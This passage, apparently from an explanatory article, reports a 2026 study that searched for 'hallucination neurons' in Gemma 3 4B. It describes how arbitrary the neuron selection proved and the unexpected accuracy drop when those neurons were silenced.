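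Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Detection worked again, but the choice of neurons was partly arbitrary. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma 3 4B across three data sets, 19 were closely correlated with neurons the classifier did not select, and training the classifier with a different penalty led it to select mostly different neurons.

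They did find a small causal effect, but in an unexpected direction. Silencing the nine neurons from the trivia questions lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, although silencing neurons that cause false answers should raise it. The scoring may be responsible, because Cavus and colleagues counted every refusal as a wrong answer. If silencing the neurons made the model abstain more often, including on some questions it would have got right, accuracy would fall. It would also fall if the neurons helped the model recall facts, and the accuracy figures don't distinguish between these explanations.
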